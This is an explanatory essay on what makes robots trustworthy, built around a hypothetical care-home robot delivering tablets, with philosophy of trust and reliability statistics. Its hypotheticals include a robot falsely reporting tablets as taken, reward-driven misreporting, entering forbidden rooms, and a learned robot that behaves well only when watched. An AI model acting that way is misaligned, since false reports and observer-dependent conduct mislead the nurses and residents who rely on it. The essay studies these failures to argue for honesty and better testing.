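# Trustworthiness as a design requirement for robots

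## Robots, their tasks and the people who rely on them

Trustworthiness, as a requirement on robots, means that a robot must deserve the reliance people place on it. This requirement has three parts: the robot must do the tasks people give it, it must not depart from what its users may rightly expect of it, and it must not deceive them. The UK principles of robotics similarly warn designers against deceiving vulnerable users. Roboticists and philosophers have drawn up longer lists. *Roadmap for Responsible Robotics* (Fisher, Slavkovik and colleagues), the report of a 2023 seminar, ends with eight concepts, including dignity, privacy and sustainability. The three-part requirement covers less, so it is easier to check a robot against it.

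Trust is the attitude of a person who relies on a robot and holds it, or the people behind it, to some standard. A robot is trustworthy if it deserves that trust, whether or not anyone gives it. A lonely resident may therefore trust a robot that isn't trustworthy, and an overworked nurse may distrust one that is. Some philosophers doubt that a machine can be trustworthy at all.

*What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) describes an imagined care home in 2036 where humanoid robots fetch and carry, and a resident asks one of them for water to take with her pills. A simpler version of that scene is enough to tell the three demands apart. A resident asks the home's robot for a glass of water and her evening tablets. The robot has to collect the right tablets from the medicine room, fill a glass, carry both down a corridor to her bedroom, hand them over and report to the nurse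 on duty.

Suppose a robot in a care home is taking water and tablets to a resident. If it drops the tablets in the corridor, it has failed at its task, but it hasn't gone anywhere it shouldn't or misled anyone. On another evening, it delivers the water and tablets on time, but on the way it enters a different resident's room and stays for a minute, and nobody can find out why. It has completed its task, but the people in the home were entitled to expect it to stay out of that room. On a third evening, it goes straight to the right bedside, where the resident is dozing and leaves the tablets in their dish, but it tells the nurse that she has taken them.

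A maker who counted only deliveries would record one failure in those three evenings, the dropped tablets. That was probably the least serious failure, because tablets on the floor are easy to see and a nurse can fetch more. After the false report, however, the nurse ticks the chart and nobody has a reason to check again.

### What counts as a robot

The usual definition of a robot comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose standard 8373, *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021), describes it as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy to perform locomotion, manipulation or positioning". "Actuated" means that motors or similar devices move it. The standard defines autonomy as the ability to carry out intended tasks based on the machine's current state and what it senses, without a person stepping in. ISO's draft revision, *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2025),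 keeps this definition of a robot.

A working group at the 2023 seminar, using the standard's older wording, noted that the definition excludes voice assistants and other pure software, because a robot has to be a physical machine. It also excludes machines that follow fixed instructions without responding to their surroundings, such as 3D printers. ISO classifies a mechanical arm that a person steers from a distance as a "robotic device", not a robot.

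Having a body changes what can go wrong with a robot. The same working group pointed out that robots can injure people, and that people tend to treat a machine that moves with an apparent goal as something like a social partner. A resident is more likely to thank the care-home robot, and to believe what it says, than to do the same with a medicine dispenser on the wall.

ISO classifies robots by mechanical structure and by intended use. The classes based on use are industrial, service and medical robots. Industrial robots work in industrial automation. Service robots do useful tasks for people or equipment, and ISO's examples include serving items to someone at home. A robot that its maker intends as medical equipment is classed as a medical robot, not a service robot. The care-home robot could therefore be a service robot or a medical robot, depending on what its maker says it is for.

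### How many there are

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's association, has compiled statistics for three decades. Its *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (September 2026) puts the stock of industrial robots at a record 5 million in 2025, more than double the number seven years earlier. Factories installed over 600,000 that year, and IFR forecasts 655,000 installations for 2026. IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* reports sales of almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, nearly half of them for transport and logistics, and about 34.2 million consumer service robots, mainly for household jobs. The service robot figures come from a sample of 238 suppliers, and IFR does not scale them up to the whole industry, so the true totals are presumably higher.

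Humanoids, robots shaped roughly like people, get much of the attention but are still few, and counts of them vary. Rachman and colleagues give about 2,500 shipped in 2024. For 2025, IFR counted about 7,000 sold, while the consultancy Omdia estimated about 13,000 shipped, according to the news agency WAM's *Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production in 2025* (2026). IFR's figure covers only machines taller than 140 cm and, according to Reuters' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year*, leaves out consumer and military models. That probably explains part of the gap, since Omdia's total includes 4,200 machines from Unitree, a Chinese maker that sells widely to laboratories, schools and consumers. Definitions also differ. IFR does not require legs, whereas the draft ISO vocabulary counts travelling on lower limbs as part of moving like a human.

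Counts of humanoid robot shipments for the first half of 2026 differ too. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives three: 19,100 worldwide according to the research firm Smart Analytics Global, more than 22,000 according to Counterpoint Research, and over 30,000 according to a Chinese industry alliance that counted only Chinese makers. IDC, another research firm, later put the worldwide total at nearly 25,000, according to Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026).

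Forecasts for the whole of 2026 vary even more. Berg Insight predicts 16,000, according to I-Connect007, which is lower than any of the counts for the first six months. Smart Analytics Global expects close to 60,000, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share*. Rachman and colleagues use a projection of around 82,000 from Yano Research, and Reuters cites 90,000 from Bank of America. The growth is clear, but anyone who quotes a single number for humanoids should name its source.

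Few of these robots fetch things for people. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* puts more than 60% of shipments in entertainment, performance, research and "data production", and 13% in manufacturing. IFR's secretary general, Susanne Bieller, told Reuters that carmakers were trying out humanoids in single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers per plant, and that many buyers wanted the robots to generate data for improving AI models. The care-home robot is therefore slightly ahead of current practice, but the data are being used to develop a way of controlling robots that makes their behaviour harder to predict.

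### Planned control and learned control

Under planned control, engineers set out the robot's steps and rules explicitly, or write software that works out the steps from an explicit goal. The draft ISO vocabulary calls this breakdown of a task into subtasks and motions "task planning". The subtasks for delivering the evening tablets might be to go to the medicine room, pick up the dish with the resident's name on it, fill a glass, go to her room, put both on the table and report. For each journey, the robot compares its sensor readings with a stored map to work out where it is, then computes a path. Another program works out how each joint has to move. All of this is subject to explicit rules, such as one that bars the robot from every bedroom except the one it is delivering to.

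An engineer can read such a program. If the robot turns into the wrong room, she can use a good log to find which step or rule sent it there. For example, someone may have written a rule to make way for wheelchairs by backing through the nearest open door, and forgotten that the doors on that corridor lead to bedrooms. The engineer can also search the program for that kind of conflict before the robot enters the home. However, she cannot tell from the program alone whether the robot will succeed in practice. The camera may misread a label, and tablets can slip out of a gripper that followed its instructions exactly.

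In learned control, a robot's movements come from a trained neural network rather than from steps a programmer wrote out. One such network, a vision-language-action model, turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot movements. To train it, developers collect recordings of robots doing tasks, often with a person steering, that pair each camera image with the movement the robot made at that moment. A training program then adjusts the network's numerical weights, which can number in the billions, until the network's output comes close to the recorded movements. In use, the network takes in the latest image and the instruction and outputs the next short stretch of movement. The robot makes that movement, and the cycle repeats with a new image until the task is over.

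Learned robots are attractive because they can deal with a wider range of situations than planned ones. A planned robot may stop in front of a lidded beaker if its program has no entry for one, while a learned robot trained on hundreds of different cups may well handle it. Rachman and colleagues write that general-purpose AI models have an "astonishing ability" to run robots, but they also call today's more versatile robots glitchy and note that most deployed robots still do one repetitive job.

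The drawback is that nobody can tell how the robot will behave by inspecting its weights. The network contains no explicit rule against entering other people's bedrooms. If the robot makes the detour, engineers can feed the recorded images back through the network and perhaps reproduce the turn, but they will not find a rule that explains it. They have to predict the robot's behaviour mostly from what it did in trials, and situations that no trial contained keep arising in a care home, such as a laundry trolley across the corridor, a visitor's dog, or a resident who calls out from the wrong doorway.

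The false report could come from either sort of robot. A programmer may have written a rule that sends "She has taken them" as soon as the dish is on the table, assuming that residents take what they are handed. A learned system that also produces speech may produce the sentence because deliveries in its training material usually ended that way. Someone who reads the program can find and correct the faulty rule. Developers can train the learned system further and test it again, relying on the new tests to judge whether the fault is gone.

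Many robots combine learned and programmed behaviour. For instance, a robot may use a learned network to recognise and grasp things within a written plan for its routes and stops. It is therefore important to know which part controls which behaviour. Rachman and colleagues say that people must be able to predict a robot's behaviour to use it.

Engineers approach the problem through specification and verification. A specification states what a system must do, precisely enough that people can check the system against it. Verification is checking that the system meets its specification, and ISO asks for objective evidence that it does. For example, "The robot enters no bedroom except the one it is delivering to" would work as a specification for either sort of robot. The evidence can include an analysis of the program itself if the robot uses planned control. Evidence for learned control is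 largely a record of trials, unless engineers add a separate, readable program that stops the robot at the door.

### The people around the robot

The ISO vocabulary has terms for the people who run a robot. The operator starts, monitors and stops it, and the task programmer prepares its instructions. The index of the 2025 draft has no entry for a user, an owner or a bystander, although together these people have the most at stake in a care home.

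A user is anyone who gives the robot tasks or relies on the result. In the example, the resident and the nurse who reads the report are both users, and they may want different things from the robot. The resident might prefer it not to report tablets she has left in the dish.

The owner decides where the robot works and which tasks it takes on, but the care home using the robot may not be its owner. IFR reports that a growing number of suppliers in transport and logistics rent robots out as a service, and that this is already the dominant model in that sector in the United States. A care home with such a contract would direct the robot every day but might have little say over a software update that changed its behaviour overnight.

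Bystanders, such as the resident whose room the robot enters or a visitor who meets it in the corridor, did not ask for the robot and may not know what it is doing. At the 2023 seminar, Ufuk Topcu of the University of Texas argued that an autonomous machine's actions must convey its intention and strategy to the people who deal with it, and gave the example of pedestrians facing a self-driving car. The resident has the same need when the robot enters her room, and she has no manual to consult.

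The maker designs the robot, writes or trains its control system and tells buyers what it can do. Fisher and colleagues want companies to be open about their products' limits as well as their capabilities, to supply proper manuals and to train users. These measures matter a good deal when the control system is learned, because the maker, not the care home, ran the trials.

Some robots also rely on a remote operator, a person who takes over their movements from somewhere else. IFR notes that most present uses of humanoids are specialised and often need such a person. Michael Milford, a roboticist at Queensland University of Technology, told the seminar that he expects much robotic work to stay partly supervised, and he wants robots that can detect when a situation is beyond their abilities and hand over to someone. The draft ISO vocabulary describes a semi-autonomous mode in which a person's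 commands can override the program and the program can override the person, for example to avoid a collision. If the robot drops the tablets in that mode, someone may have to check the log carefully to tell whether the program or the operator released them. The resident may also believe she is alone with the robot while the operator, a stranger to her, watches through its camera.

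## What makes a robot trustworthy, and not only trusted or reliable

Trust, reliability and trustworthiness are different things, though a nurse who has worked alongside the care-home robot for a month might use the words interchangeably. She can say that she trusts the robot without knowing much about it. Reliability is the probability that a robot completes a stated task under stated conditions, which she could estimate by counting deliveries. A robot is trustworthy if it deserves trust. Her trust doesn't show that it does, and her count of deliveries is only part of the evidence.

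### Reliance, trust and commitment

People rely on chairs, but many philosophers of trust would deny that anyone trusts a chair. Annette Baier explained the difference in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) by considering what happens when things go wrong. Immanuel Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, he might have disappointed them, but he wouldn't have let them down or betrayed them, because they were relying only on his habits. In Baier's view, people who trust someone rely on that person's good will towards them, and accept that this gives that person a chance to harm them.

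People can keep relying on something after they stop trusting it. In Baier's example, someone has poisoned food at a local shop. Customers may have no choice but to keep buying there, and they may then rely on the security guards to frighten off poisoners. Similarly, a resident who has no other way to get her tablets at night can keep relying on the robot long after she has stopped trusting it.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, Katherine Hawley held that to trust someone to do something is to believe that she has a commitment to do it and to rely on her to meet that commitment. Her motive for meeting it doesn't matter, so trust doesn't require good will. Hawley imagined a colleague who regularly brings too much lunch to work because he is a bad judge of quantities. Someone who eats the leftovers relies on him, but has no right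 to feel betrayed on a day when there are none. If the two enjoy eating together and discuss the next day's lunch, he may have taken on a commitment, and then he would owe an apology if he had no food to share.

This account is easier to apply to robots because it doesn't require a machine to have good will, but robots don't make promises either. In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, Simion and Kelp (2023) reject the idea that a robot has whatever commitments its designers built into it. They imagine a program for diagnosing cancer whose design leaves it unable to recognise the simplest tumours. On the view they reject, this program would be no less trustworthy than one that finds those tumours, because it works exactly as designed. They also object to Hawley's view that a person can be trustworthy by avoiding commitments. A self-driving car that never accepted a destination would break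 no commitments, but nobody would call it trustworthy.

### A disposition to meet obligations

Simion and Kelp define trustworthiness as a disposition to meet one's obligations. A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way, including in situations that have not yet arisen. A machine is maximally trustworthy with regard to an action if it has the strongest possible disposition to meet its obligations to perform it. The closer it comes to this, the more trustworthy it is.

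To call a machine simply "trustworthy" is to claim that it is trustworthy enough in all the actions that matter to the people talking. The context determines which actions matter and how trustworthy the machine must be. A resident who asks whether the robot is trustworthy is probably thinking of her tablets and her privacy. The manager may also care whether it keeps a proper log, so the two could give different answers about the same robot without either being wrong.

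Simion and Kelp derive a machine's obligations from its functions, and they distinguish two kinds of function. A design function comes from what the designers intended. An etiological function comes from history. Earlier things of the same kind did something useful, which helps explain why such things still exist. Hearts have the etiological function of pumping blood. Knives have both kinds, since their makers intend them to cut and people keep knives because earlier ones cut well. When the two conflict, Simion and Kelp give priority to the norms that come from the etiological function. They apply this to the flawed cancer program. It does what its designers planned, but people keep using diagnostic programs because those programs find tumours, and this one misses them.

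That answer works less well for a new kind of machine, such as care-home humanoids. These robots have hardly any history, so most of their obligations would have to come from their design, and a bad design would again excuse bad behaviour. Simion and Kelp could reply that the robot belongs to some older kind, such as delivery robots, but then its obligations to people would depend on which kind is chosen.

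Carter (2023), in *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, raises a different objection. He doubts that the account extends beyond machines whose function is to represent something correctly, such as whether a scan shows a tumour. His counterexample is YouTube's recommender system, whose function is to keep people watching. It could meet every obligation arising from this function and still spread conspiracy theories widely. Kelp and Simion (2024), in *Trustworthy AI*, accept this result. They say the system would be trustworthy when it comes to keeping people watching, just as someone who promptly carries out a killing for his boss is a trustworthy gang member. In their view, the harm gives people a moral reason to change the system or stop using it, but doesn't make the system less trustworthy.

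This is hard to accept in a care home. Suppose a company sells a robot to get medication charts filled in on time, and homes keep buying it because inspectors like complete charts. A robot that reports every tablet as taken, whether or not it was, would serve its function well. Kelp and Simion could call it a trustworthy chart-filler and still say the home has a moral reason not to use it. But a nurse who had given someone a second dose, or missed a first one, because of such a chart would surely say the robot did not deserve her trust.

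The difficulty is explaining where the obligations come from. Kelp and Simion discuss a rival proposal, that a machine's obligations come from the norms that should govern the social practice it takes part in. They reject it partly because it would impose moral norms on factory machinery that has replaced human workers. But the proposal has some appeal for the care-home robot. If the robot takes over a carer's job of reporting on the tablets, it seems right to hold its reports to the same standard as the carer's.

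The three-part requirement keeps the idea of a disposition and names the obligations directly. Simion and Kelp object that official lists of the features of trustworthy AI don't explain why their items belong on them, and the same objection could be made of this requirement. Baier's idea of vulnerability suggests an explanation. A resident who relies on the robot needs it to bring the tablets. She also has to let it near her room and her belongings, and the nurse has to rely on its reports of things the nurse did not see. Each part of the requirement covers one way the robot could leave these people worse off for having relied on it.

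### The case against trustworthy robots

The philosopher Mark Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, argues that no present machine can be trustworthy. His target was an expert group set up by the European Commission, which wanted AI technology itself to be trustworthy, as well as the people and organisations behind it. Applied to robots, his argument goes as follows:

1. Only something that is capable of being trusted can be trustworthy.
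2. Trust, unlike reliance, requires that the trusted party act out of good will, or out of a commitment for which others can hold it responsible.
3. Robots have no emotions, so they have no good will, and nobody can hold them responsible for what they do.
4. Therefore robots cannot be trustworthy, and people can only rely on them.

To support the claim about motives, Ryan compares three accounts of trust. On the rational account, for which he cites Nickel and colleagues, trust is a prediction about what someone will do, and motives are irrelevant. On the affective account, drawn from Baier and others, the trusted person acts out of good will. On the normative account, the trusted person does what they ought to do because they are committed to the relationship. All three accounts involve confidence in the trusted party, a belief in its competence, and vulnerability to what it does. Ryan accepts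 that AI can satisfy these shared conditions, but he argues that the rational account describes only reliance, since it does not allow for betrayal, and that AI does not meet the further requirements of the affective and normative accounts.

Mark Coeckelbergh takes a broader view of what people can trust. In *Can we trust robots?* (2012), he argues that robots are neither human nor mere tools, and he treats trust less as a choice individuals make and control and more as something already present in social life. According to Ryan, Coeckelbergh thinks machines can contribute to a "quasi trust" because they appear to people as something like another person. Ryan calls this misplaced trust. Ryan seems to be right about trustworthiness, because how a robot appears to a resident can explain why she trusts it without showing that it deserves her trust.

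The claim that trust needs a particular motive is easier to attack. Hawley's account has no such requirement. Simion and Kelp add that people ask whether manufacturing robots and self-driving cars are trustworthy, and that the answer can be yes or no although these machines have no good will or character. Even Karen Jones, who ties trust to good will, extends the idea of having a will to firms and government bodies. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes her as saying that only agents, "natural or artificial, can be trusted". A resident can trust a pharmacy chain, although the chain has no feelings. Ryan could answer that a chain consists of people who have feelings and can answer for what it does, but his argument would then rest more on responsibility than on feelings.

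The answer also depends on whether a machine can betray anyone. Kelp and Simion analyse betrayal by distinguishing predictive expectations, which are beliefs about what will happen, from normative expectations, which concern what a person is entitled to hold someone to. In their version of Hawley's lunch example, people who see a colleague bring extra sandwiches every day can predict that he'll bring them tomorrow, but they aren't entitled to demand it. If betrayal is a failure to meet a normative expectation, then an AI can betray people, because norms apply to how it works. Some may insist that betrayal requires more than this. Kelp and Simion reply that people ordinarily talk of trusting a well-maintained car and distrusting an old wreck, and that a philosopher who calls all such talk mistaken has to explain the mistake.

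That reply is not decisive, since people also say that they trust a ladder. Kelp and Simion's further argument is worse. They write that AI systems already diagnose certain cancers better than doctors do, so a theory of trustworthiness ought to allow people to trust these systems, because patients may otherwise refuse to rely on them. This is a reason to hope that machines can be trustworthy, but it isn't evidence that they are.

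Ryan's claim about responsibility is harder to dismiss. In *How Can We Trust a Robot?* (2018), the roboticist Benjamin Kuipers says that bearing responsibility involves caring about the consequences of failure, such as losing one's freedom or resources. He thinks it is unclear whether robots will ever be able to care in this way. For now, only the designer, manufacturer or owner cares if society excludes a robot. Kuipers argues that this is enough to hold robots to society's norms, because they have a reason to build and run robots that follow those norms.

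Perhaps, then, people who say they trust a robot are really trusting its makers. Fei Song defends something close to this in *Network of AI and trustworthy* (2023). She treats an AI system as part of a network that also includes people. The network deserves trust if its technology is reliable and its people are trustworthy. Sweeney (2023) similarly argues that trust in a social robot, unlike trust in a human, must rest on an independent judgement of how reliable the product is. Kelp and Simion object that a network can treat some group unjustly even if all its people have good will and all its machines are reliable. They also find it no more plausible that a network could betray someone than that an AI could.

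The makers' view explains complaints well. If the robot enters a resident's bedroom, she can demand an explanation from the care home or the maker, and it would be pointless to demand an apology from the robot. But an honest company can still supply a robot that should not be trusted. Two of its machines may differ because one received a faulty update, and the nurse needs to know which one she can leave alone with the medicine. She also needs a word for that difference. Ryan would presumably call the better machine "more reliable", but reliability would then have to include staying out of bedrooms and reporting truthfully, as well as making deliveries.

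Much of this dispute is therefore about what to call the property, and an engineer can test for it under either name. Ryan's warning about responsibility matters more in practice. A maker could advertise a robot as trustworthy and, after an accident, speak as though the robot had betrayed people's trust, even though calling a robot worthy of reliance doesn't transfer any blame to it.

### Reliability and beneficiality

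Engineers also distinguish reliability from trustworthiness. In the 2019 talk *Verifiable Autonomy and Responsible Robotics*, Michael Fisher, a computer scientist then at the University of Liverpool, divided trustworthiness into at least two aspects (Fisher, 2019). Reliability concerns whether the robot works reliably and predictably, and beneficiality concerns whether it is trying to help people and not to harm them. A robot could be reliable without being beneficial if it always reached the right bedside in order to copy the resident's bank details, or beneficial without being reliable if it tried to help her but kept dropping the glass.

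By "trying," Fisher means something more technical than having the motives that Ryan says machines lack. He proposes putting a robot's high-level decisions in a separate program, called a rational agent, which holds explicit beliefs and intentions and must have explicit reasons for its choices. Ordinary control software handles the low-level movements. Engineers can then inspect the program to see what options the robot had and why it chose one. An intention is something written in the software, so nobody has to assume that the robot has feelings. Fisher says that evidence for both aspects is difficult to get for most practical robots, but that a suitable design and mathematical checking can give people much greater confidence, especially about beneficiality.

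A robot under learned control may have no such program. Fisher's division still applies, but developers have to look for beneficiality mainly in trials.

Kuipers explains why a robot that is good at pursuing its goal may be bad for the people around it. AI textbooks typically have a machine choose the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. In practice, Kuipers writes, utility is usually the machine's own expected reward. He illustrates the danger with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two prisoners must each decide whether to testify against the other. If both stay silent, each gets one year in jail. If both testify, each gets three. If only one testifies, he goes free and the other gets four years. Each prisoner is better off testifying whatever the other does, so two prisoners who care only about their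 own sentences get three years each, when they could have served one year each if they had trusted each other to stay silent.

Kuipers concludes that maximising one's own reward tends to exploit other people's vulnerability and so destroys their trust. For example, if the care home robot's reward depends on the number of deliveries it completes per hour, it earns more by reporting "taken" and leaving than by waiting while a sleepy resident finds her glasses. The nurse is vulnerable because she believes the report. Kuipers proposes designing robots to follow social norms, which exist to discourage this kind of exploitation. He adds that norms apply in situations too complex for simple rules to capture, so robots will have to learn much of this from experience.

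Good intentions aren't enough either. Baier describes a babysitter who starts painting the nursery purple because he thinks it would look better. He means well, but he has acted in an untrustworthy way, because the parents did not entrust him with the decoration. Likewise, a robot might enter a bedroom to pick up a fallen blanket, or falsely tell the nurse that a resident has taken her tablets to spare the resident a scolding. Under Fisher's definition, both would count as attempts to help. The requirement that a robot keep to what its users may rightly expect, and the ban on deceiving them, rule out conduct that beneficiality alone would allow.

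### A good record and a good disposition

Suppose the care-home robot uses learned control, and its developers made the training recordings with a supervisor in the corridor. The supervisor appears in the camera images near every bedroom door, so the network learns an unintended rule, which is to stop at other people's doors only when someone in uniform is in view. The care home then tests the robot for a month with a nurse walking behind it. The robot never enters the wrong room in 1,000 deliveries, but it does so one night when the corridor is empty.

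The record of those 1,000 deliveries was accurate, but it came entirely from conditions in which the robot behaves well. Another 1,000 supervised deliveries would have added almost no information. The robot was disposed to stay out of bedrooms only while a nurse was watching, and the trial had no way to distinguish this from a disposition to stay out at all times. This can happen without anyone planning it and without the robot wanting to hide anything. The flaw in the test is serious because users depend on the robot most when they aren't there to watch it.

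In *Disappointed Yet Unbetrayed*, the philosopher Edward Hinchman argues that someone can betray another person's trust even while doing what she was trusted to do. She may do it only because a third person forces her to, or she may have forgotten the trust and would have refused if she had remembered. Similarly, a robot might stay out of bedrooms only because the doors are locked. Its perfect record would be little evidence of how it would behave in a home without locks. If the maker instead fits the robot with a program that stops it at bedroom doors, the restraint stays with the robot when it moves to another home, and it's reasonable to count this as part of the robot's disposition.

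A poor record can also mislead people. Kelp and Simion argue that a device with a function ought to fulfil it when it is working normally in normal conditions. A satellite navigation device that nobody installs guides no one, but it doesn't breach any obligation. Similarly, a robot that misses half its deliveries during a flood may work perfectly well in a dry building. But a maker could use this qualification to excuse failures, for example by calling an empty corridor at night abnormal. Buyers therefore need to know which conditions the maker counts as normal before they can judge the robot by its record.

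A record is still often the main evidence anyone has of a robot's disposition, and it becomes better evidence as the trials become more varied. The care home could have detected this robot's fault by running some deliveries with no one visible to the robot and watching through a hidden camera, but only if a tester had thought to try that condition.

### Why people's trust is poor evidence

The nurse sees the robot every day, but her trust in it doesn't guarantee that it is trustworthy. People can misjudge trustworthiness in either direction. Kelp and Simion describe a prankster who surrounds a perfectly trustworthy person with false evidence against him, so that nobody could reasonably trust him. Experiments suggest that with robots, people more often make the opposite mistake, which researchers call overtrust: relying on a robot more than its abilities warrant. A person can do this by underestimating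 how likely the robot is to make a mistake, how much harm the mistake would do, or both.

In *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots* (2015), Salem, Lakatos and colleagues discussed an experiment they ran in a house at the University of Hertfordshire. Forty people aged 19 to 60 took part, one at a time. Each was supposedly visiting a friend for lunch but found only the friend's robot at home. The robot worked correctly for some participants, but for others it got a selection they had made wrong and occasionally moved in the wrong direction. It then made four odd requests, including asking the visitor to throw away a pile of the friend's unopened letters, pour orange juice into a plant, and look up a recipe on the friend's laptop, for which it supplied the password.

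Participants who met the faulty robot rated it significantly less trustworthy in the questionnaire, but the two groups did not differ in their willingness to do what the robot asked. When the researchers asked participants to explain themselves, 26 of the 40 gave answers that amounted to following instructions without question, which the researchers called "autopilot mode". Six expressed regret, and eight mentioned that they were in an experiment or would not normally behave like that.

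This last group is a reason to interpret the result with care. Salem and colleagues did not ask directly whether people had complied because it was an experiment, so the true number may be higher than eight. Some participants regarded the robot as an extension of the researchers, and a few brought up Stanley Milgram's studies of obedience to authority. One said that "you trust the robot has been programmed appropriately". This looks a lot like trust in the makers, which was not foolish in a university laboratory. The participants also had little to lose, because the letters and the plant belonged to someone else. With only 40 people, the experiment could also have missed a moderate difference in compliance between the groups.

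*Overtrusting robots*, a 2021 review by Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues, describes a second well-known experiment, which had more at stake. Robinette and colleagues put people into a realistic emergency, and participants had a strong tendency to follow a robot that had behaved faultily earlier instead of following the emergency signs. The review also describes work in which a robot used the techniques of confidence tricksters. It got participants to reveal sensitive personal information, go along with its suggestions and gamble money.

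These experiments are old, and they mostly observed people during a first, brief encounter. Several of Salem's participants said they were absorbed by the novelty of the robot and would have done anything it asked. Someone who lives with a robot for a year may become more careful or stop paying attention. Salem and colleagues called for long-term studies for this reason. They were particularly worried about people with dementia, who might take an overdose if a malfunctioning robot reminded them of the same dose several times.

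Mazzola, Ali and colleagues (2025) argue in *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* that trust cannot be measured as a direct function of trustworthiness, because it also depends on the person and the situation. They want robots to make their intentions and reasons clear, so that people can form what they call "justified trust". But they warn that explanations from large language models, which power today's chatbots, can be convincing without reflecting how the robot reached its decision. This is a position paper with no experiment, but the concern is reasonable. If the robot explained why it had entered the bedroom, the resident might be reassured by a reason unrelated to the actual cause.

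Trust questionnaires have the same problem, because they record what a person thinks or feels about a robot after seeing only some of its behaviour. They are useful for finding out whether residents are afraid of the robot, or whether a visible fault has reduced their confidence in it, as happened in Hertfordshire. But the same experiment suggests that they are a weak guide to what people will do. The ratings can also reflect things that have little to do with performance. Salem and colleagues cite earlier work in which occasional mistakes in a humanoid's gestures made people like it more, although the mistakes made it less predictable.

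A single score for trust can also hide what the person is trusting the robot to do. Salem and colleagues separate trust in a robot's physical safety, trust that it will function as specified, and trust in its "intentions" or those of its programmers, such as trust that it won't secretly send health information to a doctor. A resident might be sure the robot will never fall on her but have no idea where its recordings go. If a questionnaire asks only how much she trusts the robot, her answer may reflect her confidence in its physical safety.

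Above all, people cannot rate what they have not seen. If the care home surveyed its staff after the evening when the robot reported the tablets as taken while they were still in the dish, the nurse would give the robot full marks, because its report was prompt and clear and she had no reason to doubt it.

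## Performing the assigned task: what reliability means and how it is measured

A count of deliveries would give the care home better evidence than a survey of its staff, but someone first has to decide what to count. A reliability figure means little without a stated task, set of conditions and period. Suppose the maker calls its robot "99.9% reliable" and the home needs 40 deliveries a day. If the figure applies to each delivery, the chance of a 30-day month without a failure is only about 30%. If it is the chance of a failure-free month, the home would wait about 80 years on average for its first failure.

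The definition of the task can change the figure just as much. *LA4VLA* (2026), which tests a robot arm, counts a book as shelved once it is halfway in. The arm passes a button test if it presses the right button at least once, even if it also presses wrong ones. *WISE* (2026) counts half-finished work as failure, while *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) gives credit for each completed step of a long task, so a score of 80% with partial credit may be a worse result than 70% without it. With the evening tablets, a maker might count a delivery as soon as the dish touches the table, while a nurse might count it only if the right resident has the right tablets.

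The conditions under which reliability is measured include any help the robot gets. In the real-world tests in *WISE*, testers returned the robot and objects to their starting positions before each of 20 trials and allowed no retries or human intervention. A care home might let its robot try a grasp three times and then call a remote operator. The same robot would probably score higher under those rules, and both scores would be correct.

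### Capability, robustness and safety

A robot is capable of a task if it can do it at all, so a single success proves capability. Videos of robots are therefore weak evidence of reliability. Koetsier warns in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* (2026) that a polished demonstration shows only what a robot can do in ideal conditions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), which concerns software rather than robots, argues that capability and reliability need separate measurements because improving the first does not automatically improve the second. Similarly, Quartey writes in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) that a robot with a wider range of abilities may still misunderstand a request or act without getting the intended effect.

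Robustness is the ability to keep succeeding when conditions change, even slightly. In *Hierarchical Vision Language Action Model Using Success and Failure Demonstrations* (2025), a robot had to pack a sponge or a towel into a container and close the lid. When the researchers switched to sponges and towels of other colours, the standard system's success rate fell from 60% to 55% with the sponge and from 45% to 30% with the towel. Drops of this size could be partly chance.

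*Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (2026) reports tests of π0.5, a vision-language-action model from Physical Intelligence. π0.5 succeeded in 19 of 20 trials when asked to put a named object in a named place. It failed all 20 trials of each of two other kinds of request: those that described the object indirectly, for example as the thing that controls a cursor instead of as a mouse, and those that required a choice, such as picking the smallest object. Chance cannot explain this difference. The paper promotes a rival system, which completed all 60 trials, and the tests presumably suit that system. One could also say that π0.5 lacks the capability to interpret such requests. Either way, a care home that had tested a robot only on "bring the white dish" would not know whether it could follow "bring the tablets she takes before bed".

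A robot is safe, as the term is used here, if it does no harm when it fails. A delivery robot that stops in the corridor whenever it is unsure could be very safe but almost useless, while a welding robot behind a fence could be extremely reliable and still injure anyone who climbed over.

### How small failure rates add up

Rachman and colleagues point out that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time makes 100 mistakes a day. Small error rates also add up over the steps of a long task. Suppose a delivery consists of 20 steps, such as reading the label, closing the gripper and turning off the tap, all of which must succeed. If the robot gets each step right 99% of the time, it will complete about 82% of deliveries (0.99^20). To complete 99% of them, it would need to get each step right about 99.95% of the time.

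This assumes that one failed step ruins the delivery. If the robot notices each failure and can retry that step once, again with a 99% chance of success, the success rate for the whole delivery rises to about 99.8%. Noticing failures can improve reliability more than a slightly better gripper would, but the robot can't retry after some failures, such as handing tablets to the wrong person.

### How many trials it takes

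If a robot fails with probability *p* on each trial, the chance that it completes *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a robot that fails once in 1,000 trials, this chance drops to 5% at 2,995 trials. So if the robot makes 3,000 deliveries without a failure, the care home can claim with 95% confidence that it is at least 99.9% reliable, because a less reliable robot would have had less than a 5% chance of completing them all. At 40 deliveries a day, the test takes 75 days.

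*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, gives a shortcut. After *n* trials without a failure, the highest failure rate still compatible with the result is roughly 3 divided by *n*. The exact figures are as follows:

| Trials without a failure | Highest compatible failure rate, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

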